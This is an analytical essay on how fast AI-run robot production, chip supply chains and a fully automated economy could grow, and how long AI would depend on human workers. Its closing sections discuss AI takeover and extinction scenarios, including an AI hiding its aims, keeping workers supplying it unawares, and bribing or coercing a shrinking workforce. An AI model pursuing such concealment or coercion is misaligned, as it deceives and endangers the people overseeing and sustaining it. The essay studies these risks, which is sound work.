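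A very different method gives a doubling time close to Davidson and Hadshar's, which is some support for both estimates. But they are not independent checks, because both start from US data on what capital produces and assume that robots can do every job. The tables also record average costs at today's scale, and if an industry has to double within a year, its next factory may cost far more than its last. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, Binder accepts that his tables could hide a shortage of one product, such as advanced chips, inside a broader industry.

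### Why a robot's payback time is not its doubling time

Binder offers another figure that readers could easily mistake for a growth rate. If a robot costs $30,000 and replaces labour that costs $30 an hour, it pays for itself in

$30,000 ÷ $30 = 1,000 hours,

or about six weeks of work around the clock. Davidson and Hadshar make a similar calculation and get five months. They value a robot's yearly work at $240,000, much as Binder does, but assume a price of about $100,000. Binder's $30,000 is a forecast for robots that factories make in the same volumes as cars.

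If the number of robots doubled every six weeks, it would grow about 400-fold in a year. Binder's own model gives roughly a twofold rise in output. The two figures differ because the payback period is the time one buyer takes to recover the purchase price while the rest of the economy stays the same. The buyer can spend the earnings on a second robot only if a factory has one to sell. When everyone wants more robots, manufacturers have to build more robot factories, which need steel, motors and electricity from other plants that also have to expand.

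A robot also needs equipment to work with. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* puts the US capital stock, including public infrastructure such as roads and water systems, at about $34 trillion, or more than $200,000 per American worker, so the $30,000 robot is the cheaper part of an automated workplace. The value of an extra hour of robot labour also falls as robots become common, so later buyers would take longer than six weeks to recover their money.

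Davidson and Hadshar allow for some of this. A robot's price today includes only a small share of its factory's cost, because owners spread that cost over many years. If the robot population had to double within months, each batch of robots would need to cover the cost of whole new factories. This correction raises their estimate from five months to between one and two years. They then halve it, assuming that AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay makes up part of a robot's cost.

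### The first doubling takes longer

The one-year doubling time applies to an economy that already consists mainly of machinery, metals and construction. The American economy today consists largely of services and consumer goods. It has few autonomous robots and makes few of the machine tools that could produce more. Binder expects that if AGI arrived tomorrow, total production would take several years to double.

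He works through the transition in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, using electricity output as a proxy for the size of the economy because everything else needs power. If people's consumption stays at today's level and new plants start work without delay, electricity output grows as follows:

| Working hours of plants | Years until output doubles | Years until it quadruples | Years until it is eight times as large |
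|---|---|---|---|
| Present hours | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Emergency pace | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

The first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3, assuming the emergency pace for plants, half of output going into investment, and a six-month construction delay.

An economy that doubles every four years grows by only about 19 per cent during a one-year delay, so a government would have much more time to act at the start of an industrial explosion than later. But growth rates differ widely between industries, and in Binder's model, machinery and metal production double within months.

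A simpler calculation in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* shows how little it might take to start the process. Suppose investors put a share s of national output each year into a separate, fully automated sector that reinvests everything it makes and grows at rate g. If an economy needs capital worth k years of its output, the new sector matches the old economy after

t = (1/g) × ln(1 + gk/s) years.

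Cutting s, the share of output invested, delays the doubling relatively little because s is inside the logarithm. Investing 13 per cent of output leads to a doubling in about five years, and investing 0.1 per cent leads to one in about twelve. These figures hold only if the sector can make everything it needs once it has started.

### Tasks that resist automation

Some jobs might still need people. If those jobs now take up a twentieth of people's working time, everyone else can move into them as machines take over the rest. The jobs then have 20 times as many workers, so production can grow 20-fold before it runs short of people. In general, production can grow by a factor of up to 1/h, where h is the share of human work that machines cannot take over. If that share is a fifth, the limit is fivefold.

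Binder replies that by the time the economy has grown 20-fold, somebody will probably have automated the last tasks. That is plausible, but his model does not establish it. The 20-fold figure also assumes that displaced workers can do the remaining jobs. If the last task is diagnosing faults in chip-making equipment, a million former shop assistants would need years of training before they could help.

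*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) makes a related argument about weak links. If production requires many tasks and one cannot easily substitute for another, the slowest-improving task limits total output. Suppose machines raise a factory's capacity a hundredfold at every step except testing, where capacity only doubles. The factory can then sell only twice as many finished products. This can happen even if testing is automated, since an automated step can also improve slowly.

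The economists Jones and Tonetti find that automation contributed to American growth mainly by moving tasks from people, whose productivity rose slowly, to machines, which improved much faster. In their preliminary estimates, machine productivity grew at least three percentage points a year faster than human productivity in every sector they examined. On this account, tasks that stay with people continue to improve slowly and matter more as everything around them speeds up.

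Their evidence comes from a past in which automation was always partial. Binder assumes complete automation, and in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* he identifies this assumption as the real disagreement. He argues that forecasts of slow growth implicitly predict that full automation will not happen, which is a claim about technology rather than economics. That seems right about physical production, but it also makes his growth rate conditional on full automation, which nobody has demonstrated. The forum writer Vasco Grilo, introducing a crosspost of Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), comments that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is.

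The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* predicts that AI will speed up technical progress but disputes the growth rates that some modellers derive from endogenous growth theory, in which investment in new ideas drives growth. This criticism could weaken predictions that doubling times will keep shrinking, but it applies less to Binder's one-year figure, which assumes no new ideas after automation.

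Past growth is also far slower than anything in these models. In a report for Coefficient Giving, Davidson uses 30 per cent a year as the benchmark for explosive growth, which would double output in about 2.6 years, and concedes that this is very far outside the observed range. Davidson still argues that growth has sped up over the longer run of history, and that 120 years of steady growth cannot rule out another acceleration. This answers the claim that explosive growth is impossible, but it is not evidence that it will happen.

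One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* asked who would buy all the output. Consumers could absorb several doublings, since Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical production. Growth far beyond that point would depend on owners who want factories for other purposes, such as making weapons or gaining an advantage over competitors.

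### Slow adoption and regulation

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow adoption in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption by organisations. They expect adoption to take decades, because firms have to change their procedures and skills before they benefit from a new technology. In one of their examples, factories gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until their owners had redesigned buildings and work around the motors.

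Binder answers that slow adoption would only delay the explosion. Nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, so he calls a few more years "a rounding error". He also expects AGI workers to fit into firms as skilled recruits do, and points out that people adopted generative AI faster than personal computers or the internet. But opening a chatbot account takes minutes, so the speed of that adoption is weak evidence of how fast a steelmaker can replace its plant.

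Binder's calculation of the separate automated sector is a better answer. If investors could build a self-contained group of robot factories, the rest of the economy would not have to adopt anything. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would then apply only to the years of trial and error before the factories worked. Even so, a delay of ten or twenty years could determine whether institutions act before the fast growth begins.

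Regulation could also slow the process, because governments control land, building permits and grid connections. Binder accepts that rules will delay deployment but doubts that they can stop it. If one American state bans robot factories, they will move to another. If the United States gives them up and China does not, China gains a much larger industrial base. Even if both countries gave them up, they would have to stop every other country from building them, and governments would still have a financial incentive to allow the factories.

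These incentives are real, but Binder's growth rates do not include the effects of regulation. Forethought, introducing an interview with him, describes his result as roughly annual doubling even under heavy regulation, but the construction times in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* leave out regulatory delays. His argument that an automated economy could be built almost anywhere is also more plausible for a mature robot economy than for a new one. A country starting one would need chips, machine tools and electrical equipment, and might have to buy them from countries that had decided against the technology.

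## How long factories and parts take

An automated economy can only start reproducing itself once it has a large number of robots, and people would have to build the first millions in factories that they design, staff and manage. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate how long this would take. Their study for Epoch AI assumes that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work, so that demand is almost unlimited and money is no obstacle. They extrapolate from current robot production and from past jumps in demand for complex products, and they also estimate the factories, workers and parts that manufacturers would need.

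### Robot output today

| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | 2.7 years |

If the humanoid trend continued, factories would make about 75 million humanoid robots in 2031. Denain and Rivière distrust that figure because going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million, and because most buyers so far want humanoids for research or marketing. They trust the quadruped trend more because customers use quadrupeds for inspection and security.

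Later figures support their caution. The market research firm Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026 and expected over 50,000 for the year, 3.1 times the 2025 total. At that rate, shipments double in a little over seven months. Entertainment, research and data collection took more than 60 per cent of the first-half shipments, and manufacturing took 13 per cent. Another firm, Smart Analytics Global, counted 19,100 in the same months but put industrial and commercial uses above 70 per cent, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). The two firms probably classify uses differently, since a robot that greets shoppers could count as commercial.

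### Production after a sudden rise in demand

Denain and Rivière looked at wars to see how much faster production might grow. A yearly multiplier of 2.8 means output was 2.8 times the previous year's. The last two columns are calculated from their figures.

| Case | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier after | After ÷ before | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 8 months |
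| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 | 4.65 | 4.7 | 5 months |
| World FPV drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 | 30 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 16 months |

They conclude that output grew by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 a year in the most comparable cases, including planes, tanks and shells. Synthetic rubber grew much faster because it started from almost nothing, but the industry still took four years to build. Worldwide output of FPV drones, which a pilot steers through a video link, grew by a factor of less than 1.4 a year. Ukrainian output, led by small workshops, rose steeply to more than 2 million drones a year.

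The range of 1.4 to 2.2 multiplies an industry's existing yearly growth factor and is not itself a growth rate. Quadruped output doubles every ten months, so it grows by a factor of 2.3 a year. Multiplying 2.3 by 1.4 to 2.2 gives 3.2 to 5.1, which is a doubling time of roughly five to seven months. Denain and Rivière give doubling times of five to eight months for quadrupeds and 10 to 16 months for arms, wheeled robots and drones.

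In their main scenario, the jump in demand comes at the end of 2027. By then they expect the world to be making about 200,000 humanoids a year, with output doubling every nine months (a yearly multiplier of 2.5). After three years of wartime-style growth, yearly output would be between

200,000 × (2.5 × 1.4)³ ≈ 9 million

and

200,000 × (2.5 × 2.2)³ ≈ 33 million,

which they round to 10 to 30 million. Their starting point looks reasonable. Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 shipments in the third quarter of 2026, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). That is a rate of 64,000 a year, and doubling every nine months would bring it to about 230,000 by the end of 2027.

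The growth rates are more doubtful, because all six cases are ones in which production rose. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, describes a plan that fell short. In 2011 the electronics manufacturer Foxconn announced that it would put a million robots in its factories by 2014, but by 2016 it had installed 40,000. Like most robot companies, Foxconn was not under wartime pressure.

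### Building and refitting factories

Tesla's car factory in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière think a Chinese robot factory could be ready in six to nine months if money were unlimited, though 10 to 12 months is more usual. In most Western countries a new plant takes two years or more. Refitting an existing plant is quicker. Ford converted its Louisville plant to electric vehicles in eight to ten months, and Denain and Rivière estimate six to ten months for American car plants generally.

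Tesla is trying both methods for its humanoid robot, Optimus. In 2026 it cleared a car line in Fremont, California, in 46 days, and by October it was making its first production-quality robots there, according to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*. The refit took months, in line with the study, but full output will take much longer. ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wants 20,000 robots a week by the end of 2027 but warned investors that output would grow slowly at first. About 10,000 parts and production details still need work, according to *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026).

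Tesla's new robot plant in Texas is further behind. *Tesla's Optimus Ramps Up* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that construction began at the end of March 2026 and that most of the main steel frame was up nearly six months later. By that point, a fast Chinese builder would be close to trial production.

Denain and Rivière use RoboFab, a factory of the American company Agility Robotics, to estimate how much floor space the humanoid industry would need. Agility aims to make 10,000 humanoids a year in RoboFab's 70,000 square feet. Denain and Rivière assume it will make 60 per cent of that, or about 0.09 robots per square foot a year, close to the rate for cars in a car factory. Ten million humanoids a year would then take 110 million square feet, or about 20 plants the size of Tesla's existing Texas factory. Tesla hopes eventually to make 10 million a year in its new Texas plant alone, which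 would require far denser production than at RoboFab or a car factory.

Denain and Rivière estimate that 40,000 people could build the 20 plants and that 40,000 to 120,000 could run them. The estimate for running them may be low. RoboFab plans to employ 500 people, and with the same number of workers per square foot, the 20 plants would need nearly 800,000. Denain and Rivière expect larger plants to need fewer workers per square foot, and they note that companies could train most of the workers during construction.

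### The gearbox limit

An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force. A reducer, or precision gearbox, trades speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. The study's model robot uses six of the planetary type, which carry heavy loads in joints such as the thighs, and the world makes about 3 million of these a year. If robot makers bought all of them, they could build

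3,000,000 ÷ 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year.

Cycloidal reducers, common in elbows, give the same limit, since the world makes 2 million a year and each robot needs four. This is about 30 times the output of humanoids in 2025, but only about ten times what Counterpoint expected for 2026. Other parts would run short later:

| Part | Humanoids a year from today's world output | Increase needed for 10 million a year |
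|---|---|---|
| Planetary and cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 20-fold |
| Strain wave reducers | 1 million | 10-fold |
| Torque sensors and high-resolution encoders | 1.25 million | 8-fold |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | 7-fold |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 2-fold |

The real limits are lower, because other industries need the same parts. But the figures for sensors, screws and motors probably understate world output, since manufacturers publish little data. Cameras, bearings and batteries are plentiful.

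Robots with more dexterous hands would need more reducers, so fewer could be built from the same supply. The model robot has simple hands and 22 reducers, and Denain and Rivière say that very dexterous hands could triple that number or more. Tripling it would add 44 reducers. If these were all strain wave gears, the compact type that fits in wrists and fingers, today's output of 12 million would be enough for only about 210,000 robots. But warehouse work and light manufacturing don't require full dexterity, and better software has already allowed robots with simple grippers to do precise tasks.

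Tesla's target of 20,000 robots a week is about a million a year, twice the limit for the whole world. Tesla could meet that target only if gearbox production expanded rapidly or its robots used fewer of the scarce types of gearbox.

Such an expansion is possible. Reducers must be made to tolerances of micrometres, but they don't need clean rooms as computer chips do, and Chinese manufacturers are already investing heavily. Denain and Rivière expect output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 under existing plans. If demand jumped, they think output could rise 10- to 30-fold, enough to build 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

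CSET is more sceptical of such estimates. It considers forecasts of demand for components inherently speculative because robot makers have no standard list of parts. Suppliers also cannot count on large orders from robot companies and may serve bigger customers first. Unlimited demand, which the study assumes, would largely solve the problem with orders but not the uncertainty about parts, since a different robot design could face a different shortage.

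### Output at the end of 2030

Denain and Rivière combine these limits into ranges for yearly output at the end of 2030, three years after the jump in demand:

| Type of robot | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Close to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | above 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

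The humanoid figures are below the 10 to 30 million estimated from the wartime comparison, because manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building capacity. Drone production could expand sooner, since it depends less on purpose-built factories.

Forecasts that don't assume a jump in demand are much lower. Smart Analytics Global expects half a million humanoids in 2030, and IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) gives a similar figure.

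The cost of robots should fall as production rises. Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, starts from a price of about $100,000 at perhaps 10,000 robots a year and assumes that costs fall by 20 per cent with each doubling of production. Ten doublings would raise output to about 10 million a year and cut the price to about $11,000. If costs fell by only 5 per cent per doubling, at the low end of the range he cites from other industries, the price would be about $60,000.

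At today's speeds, ten million robots would also do less work than ten million people. In a survey of robot capabilities in 2026, Epoch AI found that robots typically work 3 to 10 times more slowly than people but could work 20 hours a day. Each robot would do as much in a day as a person does in two to seven hours, so ten million would replace roughly 2.5 to 8 million people working eight-hour shifts. The robots in the study's scenario would presumably be faster than today's.

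### What this means for a one-year doubling time

Denain and Rivière's study leaves out robots that help to build robots, and it assumes that ordinary people manage the whole expansion. Both assumptions make its forecasts too low for a world with very capable AI. Denain and Rivière expect robots to speed up their own production, but only after the first few waves. Their study therefore cannot refute Binder and Forethought's estimate of a one-year doubling time, which applies to an economy that robots already run.

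Some of the study's growth rates are faster than one doubling a year. But a single industry can grow quickly by taking workers, buildings and materials from others, as happened when American car factories switched to making military vehicles. An entire economy cannot do this, so wartime tank production is weak evidence that an economy could double in a year.

The study is stronger evidence about the start of an industrial explosion. New factories take at least six months to open, however much money investors have, and the first ones add little to the world's stock of machines. If yearly output of humanoid robots reached 10 million at the end of 2030 and then doubled every year, it would pass a billion in 2037.

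A commenter in *Once robots can do physical jobs*, an online discussion, expects production to reach a billion humanoids a year within about a year of superintelligence. Even if output started at 10 million a year, it would have to double every 55 days. The commenter points out that SpaceX seems to progress about five times as fast as its rival Blue Origin, which suggests that good management can overcome many bottlenecks. The fastest wartime doubling took five months, so a fivefold speedup would be enough. But wartime governments had already removed many ordinary delays, so a superintelligent manager might have much less left to improve.

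### Electricity

Denain and Rivière do not list electricity as a constraint, and the robots themselves would need fairly little of it. CSET puts a typical humanoid battery at 2 to 4 kilowatt-hours. A robot that drained a 3 kilowatt-hour battery eight times a day would draw one kilowatt on average, and ten million of them would draw 10 gigawatts, about 2 per cent of average American electricity generation. Mines, smelters and data centres would add to this. Electricity output takes years to double in Binder's model, so robot production could grow much faster than the power supply only while robot production remained a small part of the economy.

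Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that energy supply can keep up with the growth of AI until 2030, but names energy as one of the bottlenecks most likely to slow that growth. For a new factory, national supply matters less than whether it can get power at its site. If a plant takes eight months to build and its grid connection takes two years, the finished plant has to wait for the connection unless the owner installs generators.

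Grid connections already seem to be a problem. In October 2026 Tesla said that limited grid capacity and power supply were driving demand for its Megapack, a large battery that helps new sites meet connection rules. It also reported a record backlog of energy storage orders. Tesla sells these batteries, so it has an interest in saying this. If the backlog is real, customers who want batteries to avoid grid delays now face a delay in getting them.

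### Which delays planning could shorten

Planning helps most when one project has to wait for another. Suppose a company builds a plant for gear-cutting machines, then a gearbox plant, then a robot plant, and each takes eight months. The first robots arrive after two years. If the company starts all three at once, it avoids most of the 16 months of waiting, although the gearbox plant still needs another source for its first machines.

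Sean Lavelle, a US Navy engineering officer writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, wants the United States to prepare before AI reaches human level. He recommends factories that can switch quickly between designs, steady orders for short-lived equipment, and more laboratories and test ranges. A government could also approve sites and grid connections in advance. A country that did all this could avoid much of the initial delay.

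AI could also help get a new production line working, because finding the cause of a fault depends partly on reasoning. Endurance tests are harder to shorten. Many industrial customers want robots that work 99.99 per cent of the time, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*. Engineers have to run a joint nonstop for nearly seven months to learn whether it lasts 5,000 hours. Testing a thousand robots at once reveals rare faults sooner, but not wear that appears only after 5,000 hours. Heavier loads can speed up the wear, though they may also cause failures that would never occur in normal use. A government at war might skip the tests and accept more breakdowns if its factories could replace the broken robots.

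## Dependence on chips, supply chains and human workers

Robots need gearboxes and computer chips, and the data centres that run the AI directing them need chips too. No country makes advanced AI chips alone, and some stages of production depend on one or two companies. A machine workforce cannot grow for long without those companies, or without the people who run the mines, factories and power stations that supply them.

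### From quartz to a data centre

Chipmaking begins with silicon, which refiners extract from quartz. Wafer makers melt the silicon in crucibles of extremely pure quartz, much of it from mines around Spruce Pine in North Carolina. They grow the molten silicon into crystals and slice these into thin discs called wafers. Two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, lead the wafer market.

Chips and the equipment around them also need scarcer materials. China dominates the supply of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in semiconductors and military equipment. Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026) puts China's share of rare-earth refining at 91 per cent and of magnet production at 94 per cent. Rare-earth magnets go into the motors of robots and factory machines.

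A chip factory, or fab, prints circuits onto silicon wafers with light. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Its main customers are TSMC, Samsung and Intel, which have to plan their orders generations of technology ahead, according to CSET. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the leading AI processors. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported in September 2026 that TSMC's most advanced processes were in short supply and that NVIDIA and Apple were taking most of the capacity.

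AI processors use stacks of memory chips called high-bandwidth memory. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all of it. By October 2026, rising memory costs were already pushing up the prices of iPhones and MacBooks, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs?*.

The next step, packaging, joins processors and memory into one accelerator. The research firm DIGITIMES expects TSMC to package 85.8 per cent of the 26 million high-end accelerators that cloud companies will receive in 2027, according to UDN's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. Chipmaking tools used to arrive in three to six months but now take up to eight, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) gives a minimum wait of seven to nine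 months for packaging tools. Testing also takes longer. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips need three to four times as much testing time as the previous generation, and its Rubin chips may need up to seven times as much.

Estimates of how fast TSMC is expanding its packaging capacity differ. Tom's Hardware cites 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 and a target of 227,000 in 2027, which would mean doubling in about 11 months. Asianet Newsable gives 130,000 and 200,000, which would take about 19 months to double. Both rates are slower than the six-month doubling of OpenAI's computing power, though newer chips provide more computing power per wafer, which closes part of the gap.

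The shortage also gives other companies a reason to enter the business. DIGITIMES expects demand for comparable packaging at ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States to be 5.5 times as high in 2027 as in 2026, mainly for server processors. Some Amazon AI chips should use Intel's own packaging method in the first half of 2027, and some Google chips should follow a year later. TSMC's hold on packaging could therefore loosen within a few years, though not within months.

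Finished accelerators still need a building with power and cooling. Most very large data centres take 18 to 24 months from planning to operation, according to Opendock's *Data Center Construction Timeline* (2026). A site may need 100 to 500 megawatts or more, as the law firm Foley & Lardner's *Data Center Development Series* explains, so it can face the same grid delays as a new factory.

### RAND's build times

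*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), from the American research organisation RAND, allows longer times, with 2.5 to 6.5 years for a fab and 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data centre. It uses these ranges, for which it cites three sources, to estimate how quickly a lead in hardware would fade.

One of the three, Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*, gives total times from Exyte, which designs and builds fabs: 19 months in Taiwan, 23 in Singapore and Malaysia, 34 in Europe and 38 in the United States. According to TechSpot, the American figure covers everything from permits and design to the start of wafer production. These totals run from 1.6 to 3.2 years, so they support neither end of Sytsma's range. His longest times presumably come from his other source about fabs, a 2022 press release about Micron's memory plant in Idaho. But a company's schedule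 for one plant depends on expected demand as well as on how fast it can build. The data-centre range appears to come from a timeline by the law firm Avisen Legal, and Opendock's figure is near the short end of that range.

Exyte's figures are the better guide to how fast a side in a hurry could build a fab. Even at that speed, construction is slow compared with the growth of AI computing. If a company's computing power kept doubling every six months, it would grow ninefold in the time it takes to build a fab in Taiwan, and about 80-fold in the time it takes in the United States. Computing power could grow that much only if somebody had started building the necessary fabs years earlier.

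AI might shorten some of the time it takes to build a fab. Exyte attributes Taiwan's speed to quick permits, experienced builders and construction around the clock. Robots could work around the clock in other countries too, but they would save less time in Taiwan, where crews already do. A leading fab needs 30 to 40 million hours of labour and about 2,000 production tools, each with around 50 connections to power, gas and other supplies. The building accounts for $4 billion to $6 billion of a total above $20 billion. Most of the rest pays for machines that specialised companies have to make first. Once the building is up, installing the tools and getting them working can take another year, according to CSET.

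### A test for self-sufficiency

An automated economy is self-sufficient if it could replace every part that wears out, including the machines that make the parts, without people. Cotra's test is whether AI systems could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. An AI that was able to operate a power station would still fail this test if people were running all the power stations when they died.

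AI systems need more to maintain themselves than to run for a while, and more still to grow. A data centre keeps running as long as it has power and cooling and its hardware works. AI chips last about five to seven years, according to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, but an unattended power grid would probably fail much sooner. To maintain itself, an AI population has to replace whatever wears out. If it runs on a million chips that each last six years, it needs about 167,000 new ones a year. To double the number of chips within a year, it would need about 1.17 million, seven times as many, as well as new chip factories and power stations.

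A single missing part can be enough to fail the test. Suppose robots can make everything a fab needs except the mirrors for its lithography machines. The fabs use 100 mirrors a year and have 300 in storage. The stock lasts three years if the number of fabs stays constant, but only two if the number doubles every year, because the fabs then use 100 mirrors in the first year and 200 in the second. A machine economy that grows faster therefore has less time to learn how to make what it lacks before its stockpile runs out.

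Knowledge could also be missing. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (Cotra and Lee), the journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories, because workers learned much of the skill by practice and never wrote it down. For example, one engineer may know that a particular machine needs unusual settings to avoid a particular fault.

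In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra has since divided progress towards independence into three stages. Machines reach "adequacy" in an industry when they can produce anything at all without people. They reach "parity" when losing the AI would slow the industry more than losing the people would, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left. Suppose a fab's output falls by 98 per cent when the staff walk out. The fab is adequate, and an AI that needed it could survive the walkout, but with severe losses. People could therefore still harm such an industry long after they had lost the power to shut it down.

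### How soon machines could do without people

In January 2026, Cotra thought a self-sufficient AI population was possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about robots. Cotra thinks today's humanoids are of little use because the AI controlling them is not good enough, and AI is improving quickly. Lee thinks the bodies are also inadequate. Robot hands lack the touch and precision of human ones, and a robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor is not worth buying. He also notes that Starship's delivery robots drove reliably along pavements six years ago. He expected them to spread everywhere, but they have not. Even if a prototype were as capable as a person,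 he expects that producing the hundred million to a billion robots required would take 10 to 20 years.

The Starship example is weaker than it looks, because delivering lunches earns little. Clara Collier, who interviewed them, suggested that automating chip production would be far more profitable. Cotra agreed, since AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make. She expects AI to acquire tacit knowledge by training on the work itself or by learning quickly through trial and error. She also thinks superintelligent systems might skip humanoid robots and invent small, partly biological machines that reproduce themselves.

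Lee's argument about the last few per cent of the work is better. Robots may do 99 per cent of a job in a mine in Chile, but somebody has to be there to do the rest. People also repair cables in crawl spaces and climb telephone poles all over the world. Companies may find it cheaper to keep one person beside a specialised robot than to automate those tasks too. If so, they could automate almost everything without the machines ever becoming self-sufficient.

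Both forecasts are personal judgements, and nobody has measured how far the supply chain is from running without people. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems, and would like researchers to map their jobs and track the number as it falls. Lee would take it as a sign that people remained essential if factories bought few humanoid robots even as robotics advanced rapidly.

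### What people could withhold

People have some power over machines as long as the machines depend on them. AI Impacts argues that an AI system that killed everyone today would also destroy itself, because nobody would be left to run the grid or replace its chips. It would also have good reason not to alienate miners, technicians and grid operators, who could stop work. To be confident that it could manage without people, it would have to practise first. AI Impacts thinks people would notice an AI making its own semiconductors much more easily than they would discover its hidden aims.

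The blogger dnhkng calls this dependence the "silicon leash" and expects it to last at least a decade. An AI that seized the fabs by force could not extract tacit knowledge from engineers who refused to cooperate. This is a good argument against a violent takeover in the near future, but it is weaker if the AI first spends years working beside those engineers.

A 2025 RAND study also treats independence from people as a requirement, in this case for causing human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American (*Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*). He and two colleagues tried to disprove the hypothesis that there is no scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They examined only whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try.

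They expect that some people would survive even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. A combination of engineered pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but the AI would still have to find communities that had isolated themselves. An AI could also make the Earth uninhabitable by having factories produce a few hundred megatons of very powerful greenhouse gases.

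Vermeer's team concluded that to cause human extinction, an AI would have to make that its goal, gain control of the relevant physical systems, and persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing. It would also have to keep operating without human support, because killing the survivors would take further action after society had begun to collapse.

This last requirement is less demanding than Cotra's test. The AI would only have to keep running until the last survivors were dead, so a store of spare parts and a few robot-run power stations might be enough. An AI that did not care about its own survival could then stop working. AI Impacts acknowledges that its suicide argument does not apply to such a system. The requirement also has little bearing on a takeover without extinction, since conquerors have often kept mines and railways running with the labour of the people they defeated.

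If a government controls the AI systems, some of the people with leverage are its own citizens. It can pay them, appeal to their patriotism or arrest them if they strike. It has much less control over foreign suppliers. A government that uses AI to threaten the rest of the world may still need lithography machines from the Netherlands and processors from Taiwan.

### Why people might keep supplying the machines

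Tens of millions of people already sustain AI systems, most of them for pay. A copper miner cannot know whether the metal will end up in a data centre or a washing machine. To withhold their work from a dangerous AI, people have to know that it is dangerous and that their work supports it. An AI that hid its aims could therefore keep all these workers without doing anything unusual.

The fewer workers an AI depends on, the more practical it becomes to coerce them. Controlling tens of millions of workers in dozens of countries would require something like a world government. Cotra points out that a small group of willing or coerced helpers could be enough once an AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people. Each remaining worker would be harder to replace and so have more bargaining power, but the AI would have fewer people to bribe or threaten.

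AI Impacts replies that an AI would have to win over everyone with a necessary skill, which is much harder than persuading a few people of its own choosing. In fact it would need only enough people at each step. The arrangement of the supply chain still favours those who refuse, because stopping one essential step stops the whole chain. If production has eight essential steps, and at each there is an independent 10 per cent chance that the workers refuse, the chance that at least one step stops is

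1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 57 per cent.

Stockpiles and substitute suppliers would lower this figure. So would divisions among people, since a strike in one country can benefit competitors in another.

AI systems' dependence on humans may also shrink before anybody thinks of using it as leverage. Companies automate to save money and increase output, and each job they automate removes a little of that leverage, even if nobody intends it. Cotra doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than about two years once the technology works. That seems short for an industry that takes 19 months or more to build a fab, but she also expects companies to have automated much of the work with earlier systems by then.

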